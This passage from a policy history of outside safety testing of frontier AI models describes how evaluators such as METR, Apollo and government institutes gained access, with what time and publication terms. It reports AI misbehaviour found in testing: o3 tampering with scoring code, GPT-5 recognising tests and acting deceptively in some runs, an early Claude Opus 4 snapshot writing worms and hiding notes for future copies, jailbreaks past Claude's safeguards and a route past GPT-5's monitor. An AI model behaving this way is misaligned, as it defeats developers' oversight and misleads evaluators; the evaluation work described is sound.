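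ARC had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says ARC had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It could only ask afterwards for permission to publish research based on the work. If ARC had found something alarming, OpenAI could have kept it secret, though there is no sign that this happened.

OpenAI knew much that neither ARC nor the public could check. It had the final model and could fine-tune it. It also knew the model's size and training methods, which it withheld from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Only OpenAI knows whether ARC's findings affected the launch, though METR says there was no formal expectation that they would.

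The record for Claude is less complete. METR's *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security Proposed Reporting Requirements* (2024) lists Claude 2 among the models METR tested before release and calls the work "exploratory". But the task-by-task results in METR's 2023 report are for the older Claude v1.3.

### Why people took ARC for an auditor

OpenAI's wording probably contributed. In the technical report, it said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies" and referred readers to the system card for its first steps, where ARC's work was the most prominent outside evaluation. Barnes had also described an ambitious role for her team, saying in her talk that it should be "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us" and that ARC was trying to take on that job. When her interviewer asked in June 2023 at what point she would tell a company it couldn't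 release a model, she said her team was still working out how this would operate. A reader could easily have concluded that ARC had a veto, or would soon get one.

METR corrected this impression in the first half of 2024, describing its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Barnes told Filan that the confusion puzzled her, since her team had already told *Time* that these were not audits. She thought people might have been misled because METR was open to becoming an official auditor later. That seems right, and any evaluator runs the same risk if it talks publicly about the role it hopes to have while the contract defining its current powers is confidential.

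In 2023, Barnes wanted much stricter oversight than she had. She wanted companies to pass a safety evaluation before they built a much larger model, not only before they released one. Auditors would get the basic model and a budget for making it as capable as they could. None of this was in place. ARC had chosen its own danger threshold, and neither company was bound to stop if a model crossed it. Anthropic itself wrote in *Charting a path to AI accountability* in June 2023 that there was "no robust and comprehensive process" for evaluating advanced AI systems.

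The tests showed that a company could give outsiders an unreleased frontier model and print their results, caveats included, in its system card. OpenAI and Anthropic still do this. ARC also gained a method that worked on both companies' models, which made later tests easier to set up, but it gained no right to be invited again. METR's access to unreleased models largely lapsed after mid-2023. In its 2024 clarification, METR still called for evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and wrote that "We do not yet have such arrangements".

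## Public promises and government testers, mid-2023 to 2024

While METR was losing its early access to new models, the companies that built them were promising governments more outside testing. They made three sets of public promises in under a year:

- In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.
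- In November 2023, political and company leaders met at Bletchley Park in England and backed a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).
- In May 2024, 16 companies signed a further set at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents.

None of these promises was legally binding. A company that broke one risked embarrassment only if someone could show the breach, which depended heavily on how the promise was worded.

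| Promise | Firmest wording on outside testing | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming", drawing on "independent domain experts", for "all major public releases" | Only for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Tests "should be conducted before and after" release | Companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing |
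| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies "affirm their commitment" to external red-teaming | They "should" consider outside results "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part |

### The White House: a firm promise with a narrow scope

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. Under the White House commitments, a company that released a covered model without consulting any outside expert would plainly have broken its promise. But the companies did not say how many experts they would invite, for how long or with what access, and they did not promise to delay a launch until the experts had finished. They agreed to publish their safety evaluations but could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

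A promise of external red-teaming is also easier to keep than a promise of the kind of testing ARC had done. A company can ask a few biologists to spend about ten hours each trying to get dangerous answers out of a model. A specialist evaluation team brings tests that may have taken thousands of hours to build, along with people practised at getting a model to perform at its best. Both count as outside testing, but the biologists are much more likely to miss what the model can do.

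The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having promised to have it tested by outsiders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that when the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This made more sense for companies behind the frontier, which might never have released a model that the July wording covered.

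The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals had hoped for this sequence. The companies also agreed to test whether a model could copy itself, as ARC had done with GPT-4. ARC may not have been the reason, since other researchers also worried about self-replication.

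### Bletchley: a "landmark agreement" without a promise of access

The British prime minister described the Bletchley outcome in much stronger terms than the companies had agreed to. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. He said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them, which overlooked ARC's work on GPT-4 and Claude.

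Others understood the agreement as he did. TIME reported that nine AI companies had agreed to share their models with government institutes for pre-deployment testing. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told a parliamentary committee that nine developers had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks.

In the published statement, however, the companies only recognised that collaboration on testing was important and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice. None promised to give a particular model to a particular tester by a particular date. They may have said more in private. According to TIME, several developers had already agreed in June 2023 to give the UK priority access, and Sunak spoke of its "privileged access" to their models. But outsiders could not check whether a company had kept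 such a promise.

The statement also left it unclear which government should do the testing. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers were American, so the most important models for Britain's new institute to test were mainly the US government's responsibility. The UK could still ask to test them, and it had the advantage of an early start. It had launched the institute just before the summit and wanted it ready to assess the models due in 2024.

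### Seoul: more signatures and more discretion

A much wider group of companies signed the Seoul commitments, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Sunak said the agreement "sets a precedent for global standards on AI safety".

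The firmest promises concerned what companies would do themselves. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judged whether its model had crossed them.

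Outside testing was more optional, since a company that invited no outsiders could comply by saying so. The requirement to disclose this might still have been useful, because it would at least give customers and officials a public statement they could respond to. Companies could withhold other details of how they were meeting the commitments if publishing them would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company also made that judgment, at least at first.

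Some of the people who welcomed the commitments expected legislation to follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

### Who actually got early access

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but appears to have had no special access to unreleased models between then and May 2024. Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access to a model, which was the only publicly known case in that period of a company letting a specialist evaluation organisation test a model before release.

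Google had also paid outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for several weeks and could turn the safety filters down or off. They designed their own methods, and some worked on the testing full-time. This shows that a company could give outsiders a useful amount of time with a model without giving them access to its internals.

The earlier arrangements with METR may have lapsed partly for practical reasons. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end". Someone who seems to have worked on that collaboration later recalled that Anthropic was overhauling its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running for outsiders with proper access controls. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. One person's recollection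 is weak evidence, but it suggests that a first invitation doesn't always make the next one easier. If a company rebuilds its systems and replaces the people involved, it has to repeat much of the set-up work.

The UK institute's difficulties attracted more attention. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let it test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A month later, Meta said in its statement for the Seoul summit that it had launched Llama 3 since Bletchley. If Politico was right, this suggests that the institute did not test Llama 3 before its release.

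The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the reported lack of access, if accurate, "a major concern". MPs had questioned the technology secretary in April, but she did not confirm which models the institute would test before release. The committee asked the government to say which models the institute had tested, whether developers had made changes as a result, and whether any had declined to make them. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

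Naming companies was about the only penalty available. The parliamentary committee thought a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley, but a company could fairly reply that it had not publicly signed any such agreement. The phrase "yet to grant access" may also have meant a slow negotiation rather than a refusal. The committee could not find out which, despite its active interest in the subject.

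### A year of the White House commitments

On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described a patchy record. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Microsoft and Meta, for instance, did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a risk listed in the commitments.

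A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test specifically for self-replication but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor to it. That is a reasonable partial answer, since a model would probably need some hacking skill to spread across other people's computers. But some of the other steps ARC had tested, such as earning money, do not require hacking.

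Transformer also relayed a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the *Post* that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A company that gives its own testers only a week is unlikely to give outside evaluators longer.

Amazon's Shannon Kellogg defended the commitments as "a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments around the world. His point about their influence on policy holds up fairly well, since the Seoul signers reaffirmed most of the White House list. Chris Painter of METR thought voluntary testing could not be relied on indefinitely and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

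### Scoring 16 companies

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies had kept their White House promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

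The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. If anything, the average overstates how well the companies did, because those that made no audio or image generators got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

The average score for "third-party reporting" was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero. The two indicators behind this score concern bug bounties, which are rewards for people who find and report flaws, usually in products already on sale, so the score does not measure outside testing before release. The indicator for external red-teaming comes closer to measuring that. Eight of the 16 companies met it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House list.

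A company that scored zero may still have acted on a commitment, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. The researchers also sometimes rejected companies' own claims of compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting instead, because they took information sharing to mean telling governments or other companies something the public didn't know. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

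The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. This looks more like unravelling, in which the best performers step forward first, than like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But most of the early signers were large developers with more models to test and more staff to write about them, and some of the later ones barely developed models at all. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did or described what they were already doing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that signers of future commitments report publicly on what they have done, perhaps after six months.

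### The American agreements and the joint tests

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda usually record what two sides intend to do without creating legally enforceable duties. These let the institute access the companies' models directly, before and after release, to assess their risks. On that basis, Wang and colleagues judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic, of the 16 companies, had shown that they shared non-public information with government.

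This arrangement was clearer than anything the companies had agreed to publicly at Bletchley. It named the tester and the developer, and it covered future models, so the institute did not have to start negotiations from scratch before each launch. It also had an American agency test American models, in line with the division of labour in the Bletchley statement. The British institute was still involved through a memorandum with its American counterpart, and the two had begun to test models jointly.

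Government testers evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and for Claude they also tested the safeguards. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with those two OpenAI models and both versions of Claude. Such comparisons can show whether a new model adds much to what people can already get elsewhere, but not whether the existing models were acceptably safe.

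On the US institute's hacking challenges, o1 did better than any of the comparison models, partly because it solved some cryptography problems that none of the others had. Its abilities were otherwise broadly similar to theirs. The most uncomfortable finding was that the US testers, using publicly known jailbreaks, got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases and obtained answers it should have refused. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses at the time, but the public would still be using a model whose refusals were fairly easy to get around.

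The institutes had limited time and resources, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release. They published their findings about four weeks after Claude's launch and two weeks after o1's, too late for anyone deciding whether to use the models in the first days. The reports were still much fuller than the two pages on ARC's work published with GPT-4, and the testers released them under their own names.

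### What a government tester can do

One advantage of government testers is their classified knowledge. To judge how dangerous a model's advice is, a tester needs to know which steps in an attack are hard and who might attempt them, and AISI notes that this often requires highly sensitive information. AISI divides its staff into groups that see only what they need to, and gives each company and each pre-release test a codename. Governments also leak, but a company worried about leaks has more reason to trust these measures than a promise from a small nonprofit.

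A government is also harder for a company to refuse. METR could do little if a company stopped cooperating, but ministers can raise the matter in public or propose a law. The British institute itself had no such power. It was not a regulator and took no responsibility for release decisions. Its case for testing rested on an argument that Emran Mian, a senior official, made to the Commons committee. He welcomed the companies' own tests but said that relying on them alone would leave companies that were under commercial pressure "marking their own homework".

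The institute asked for much of what ARC had lacked. About a year after starting work, it wrote that outside evaluators needed a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune it, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. It also wanted companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and make that model's scores nearly meaningless.

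Government testers were short of time too. AISI designed its tests and drafted its reports before it received a model, leaving gaps for the results. It was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar to the one the company will release. That would bring back the difficulty ARC had with GPT-4, and the institute said that how to define "similar" was an open scientific question. More authority did not solve the problem, and in 2026 AISI was unable to properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

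### What a government tester can't promise

The expertise that makes government testing valuable also limits what the public can learn from it. When the UK government launched AISI, it promised to make the institute's work "available to the world". But an evaluator who relies on secret information about weapons can't publish the reasoning, and a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help an attacker. In its first year, AISI was still working out how to share findings that might bear on national security, even with the model's developer.

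Governments also change what they test. Sunak had asked the British institute to look at social harms as well as security, and it had invited grant applications on the subject. In February 2025, under a new government, the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Fortune (2025) reported the government's assurance that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but companies and the public can't assume that the next model will be tested for the same things.

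The American institute was just as exposed. It had developed alongside President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. The White House commitments survived, although no one had ever been responsible for monitoring them. The institute's successor, CAISI, continued testing, but the change of president had shown that a government tester's name and mission could change faster than a company's contract with an evaluator.

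A law could make a testing institute more secure. In January 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin, the British government confirmed that it would legislate to put AISI on a statutory footing, while describing the institute's role as leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. More than a year after Bletchley, the government was still working to secure access agreements with them. In October 2025, an MP asked the government to assess the effect of mandatory pre-release testing. Narayan, the minister responsible, replied in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and that developers were still taking part voluntarily.

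## Short test windows and the first published terms, 2025

By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic regularly invited outsiders to test models before major launches. Before OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini that April, it gave early access to METR, Apollo, the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, according to its system card. METR's early access had lapsed in 2023, but by now it was regularly included again. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models that METR published in partnership with the developers between August 2024 and April 2025, though several came out months after the model's launch.

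Repeat invitations are one sign of a working precedent. Another is better terms, and those improved much less steadily.

### How long the evaluators had

Many companies that use outside evaluators don't disclose how much time they give them. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the public figures, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some entries by hand. In the table below, the entries for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's system card for o3 and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the entry for the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's report. The other entries, including METR's different figure for o3, come from company and evaluator reports quoted by miclchen.

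| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
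| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |

METR had tested OpenAI's o1-preview for only six days in September 2024, so three weeks with GPT-5 was an improvement, but it didn't last. Anthropic itself described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and in February 2026 AISI got three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

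A week of access can also give an auditor much less than a week of useful testing. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was the final one. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug warning, except for a few results that METR labelled as coming from the early checkpoint.

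With so little time, evaluators mostly run the tests they already have. If a model does something unexpected, they may not have time to design a new experiment to find out why. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Evaluators also have to work from samples. METR read the model's reasoning in only 81 of its runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and warned that this was too few for confident conclusions. AISI's most thorough tests would take longer than most of the windows in the table.

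A short window just before launch also leaves the developer little time to act on the results. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the monitoring system, though that attack badly degraded the model's answers. OpenAI wrote that it was working on some of these weaknesses and would strengthen the system after launch.

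Other developers disclosed far less. miclchen's list has one entry for Google DeepMind, the tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and none for Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. The list omits models whose developers did not disclose the testing time, so a missing company may still have used outside evaluators, but customers and officials had no easy way to find out. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for model cards that came out late or not at all. METR tested two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without the company's involvement. Evaluators can do this kind of work without an invitation, but only after the release.

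### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR's evaluation of o3 had shown that longer test windows alone would not be enough. In one task, which asked the model to make a computation run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 attempts. A model that cheats to raise its score might also deliberately score low to hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work that the outputs would not necessarily reveal it. METR needed to see the model's reasoning and to have information about its training that only OpenAI had.

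METR assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead its developers or sabotage their work, or survive on its own outside their control. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes on software tasks, with a margin of error from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. GPT-5's result was in line with the long-term trend and, in METR's view, well short of what any of the three dangers would require.

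The weak point in this argument is that a modest score might not reflect what the model can do. METR used an automated monitor to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. But staff who read some of the reasoning themselves found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach. In one case it correctly identified the exact task and named METR.

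So METR gave OpenAI a list of assumptions to confirm, which it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI published a summary of three of them, with examples of its answers:

- Training had not given GPT-5 a reason to hide relevant information. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed any relevant abilities and had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. If it had, finding innocent-looking reasoning in those 789 runs would mean very little.
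- Nobody had reason to expect a big jump in the model's ability to underperform deliberately or to sabotage research. OpenAI said that the measured abilities matched what it would expect from the increase in computing power, and that it knew of no particular reason why the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR assumed.
- OpenAI's own researchers had seen nothing that contradicted METR's results. OpenAI said that it knew of no such evidence, and of no technique or internal tool that would make the model drastically better at the tasks.

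With these answers, METR concluded that all three dangers were unlikely and would probably remain so after another improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the checklist as a new method that made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

That confidence depended on OpenAI knowing the truth and telling it. When METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said that it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true. The checklist still has some value without verification. A company takes a bigger risk by lying in a specific written answer than by staying silent when nobody asks, because an employee who knows better can point to the false statement.

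METR also noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to address it would have passed before it got access, because such risks begin with internal use or theft of the model.

Apollo's tests of GPT-5 left the same uncertainty about how the model behaves when it suspects a test. GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, half the rate of o3. But it was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it deceived than in the others, which suggests that it behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. Apollo couldn't say how much of the improvement would remain if the model didn't suspect a test.

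### OpenAI's right to approve the report

In a "note on independence" in its GPT-5 report, METR said that OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later said that, as a result, METR had left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. He said none of the omissions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

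In November, METR explained the terms more fully in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now had. OpenAI could block METR's other conclusions about risk, and it still could when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR could have published GPT-5's time horizon after the launch without OpenAI's approval, because anyone with access to the model could have measured it. The checklist answers made the conclusion more convincing, but METR needed permission to publish them. An evaluator that relies more on private information therefore lets the company block more of its conclusion.

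On November 19, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve each publication in writing. The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, everything those models produce and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. It also covers the terms of the contract, so an evaluator could not have published these clauses on its own. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts research results that come from the publicly available version of a model. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, and readers can't tell which evaluators have which terms.

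OpenAI wrote that it reviews publications for confidentiality and "factual accuracy". Its informal understanding with METR did not include a review for accuracy. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a company that dislikes a conclusion about risk can usually contest some fact behind it. OpenAI also disclosed that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, as METR does, and that payment never depends on the results.

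The terms in OpenAI's excerpts were restrictive, but publishing them let rivals' lawyers borrow the wording and let lawmakers see which clauses a law might need to override.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published advice from an outside evaluator, Apollo, against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo had found that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the snapshot tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo didn't believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still recommended that Anthropic not use it internally or release it to the public.

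Anthropic did not release that snapshot. It replied in the system card that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot being far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever sets up a model gives it. Anthropic reduced this fault with further work and released a later version.

How much Apollo's advice contributed is unclear. If Anthropic already knew about the fault, it would probably have worked on it anyway, although a blunt outside warning may have made the problem harder to put off. Apollo's published warning covered only the early snapshot, so anyone who wanted to know whether the fix had worked had to rely on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic did publish Apollo's recommendation not to deploy, though it could have left it out. That makes it a little harder for another company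 to argue that publishing such advice is unthinkable.

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A company can't patch or withdraw such a model once people have copies, so OpenAI needed to know before the release whether someone could retrain it into something dangerous. To find out, it trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. It then checked whether they reached the level its safety rules call "High", which in biology means they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

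Few organisations outside the big AI companies could have repeated this training. OpenAI instead asked METR, SecureBio and a third reviewer, Daniel Kang, to criticise its methods. The reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) described the scope as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern the tests themselves, bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model.

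OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025). METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's by its own count, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five and partly addressed the sixth.

Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the fourth, so it might decide whether a model counted as "High". At METR's suggestion, OpenAI checked that test more carefully and added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. It also added a similar test built from unpublished procedures, which the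 model could not have seen in training. The retrained model still fell short of "High", and OpenAI released gpt-oss. The reviewers improved the experiment and made its result more believable, but they did not change the decision.

OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, arguably the most important, which was to provide clear criteria for what counts as "High". OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had fixed thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, nobody outside could check whether OpenAI had changed them after seeing the scores. Yet OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as implemented. Readers know that METR disagreed only because METR published its own account.

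OpenAI required one material change to that account, concerning the same recommendation. METR had mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published version when describing OpenAI's response on the criteria. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers can't see how OpenAI's text changed on the point where the two disagreed.

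### METR reviews Anthropic's case on sabotage

The gpt-oss reviewers had commented on a set of experiments. Later in August, METR began reviewing a company's whole argument that its models were safe enough in one respect. Anthropic (2025) had written a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

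METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and was free to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot of Opus 4. Anthropic completed an assurance checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5, and METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

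Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. When METR asked for details in one of those follow-up questions, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. OpenAI had given METR a similar assurance about GPT-5. Nothing suggests that assurance was wrong, but Anthropic's experience shows that a company can cooperate fully and still misreport its own training.

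METR also tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers against what employees knew. With the company's permission, it arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen the answers and so couldn't simply repeat them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is too few to prove much, but it is a better check than a company's signature, and it would be easy to repeat with more employees.

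Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR compared the full and public versions and reported that the cuts were small, accurately marked and fairly explained. The missing passages mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR asked Anthropic to at least summarise the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, because METR's conclusion depended on it. In the public version, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

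METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad intentions would have to reason about them in writing, where a monitor could catch it. METR thought this held for complicated schemes but not necessarily for simple habits. Training might teach a model to recognise a test, or to keep quiet about a goal, without any written reasoning. In that case, its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR considered this unlikely to matter for Opus 4 because the model's abilities were so limited. The objection would be more serious for a more capable model.

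An earlier version of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version had 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the issues METR had found, though some of those that remained were new. Together with the corrected answer about training, these fixes are the best evidence from 2025 that outsiders changed what a company said about its models' risks.

The review took nearly ten weeks, several times longer than METR had for most of its pre-release tests. METR had the time because Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so no launch was waiting on the review. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers, though Anthropic made no changes to METR's text. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) announced that METR would next assess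 the risk from each company as a whole, which became the model for its reviews in 2026.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results in late August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, but each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to allow the tests.

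Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

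A rival has advantages as a tester. It employs people who know how such models fail, it has plenty of computing power, and it has tests that the developer hasn't trained its models to pass. It also doesn't need the developer's money or goodwill to survive, as a small evaluator might.

But a rival company is not an independent auditor, because it competes for the same customers and gains when the other company looks careless. In a mutual exchange it also has a reason to be gentle, since the other company is reporting on its models at the same time. Readers can't tell which incentive was stronger. Like the cigarette makers, both companies also have an interest in playing down any danger that all their products share.

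Access is an even bigger obstacle to testing by rivals. METR's most useful findings in 2025 came from confidential answers about training and from an unredacted report, both of which a company least wants a competitor to read. A rival can therefore test a finished product quite well, but it is a poor choice for checking an unreleased model or a company's claims about how it made one.

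## Definitions of adequate access and the first legal rules, 2024 to mid-2026

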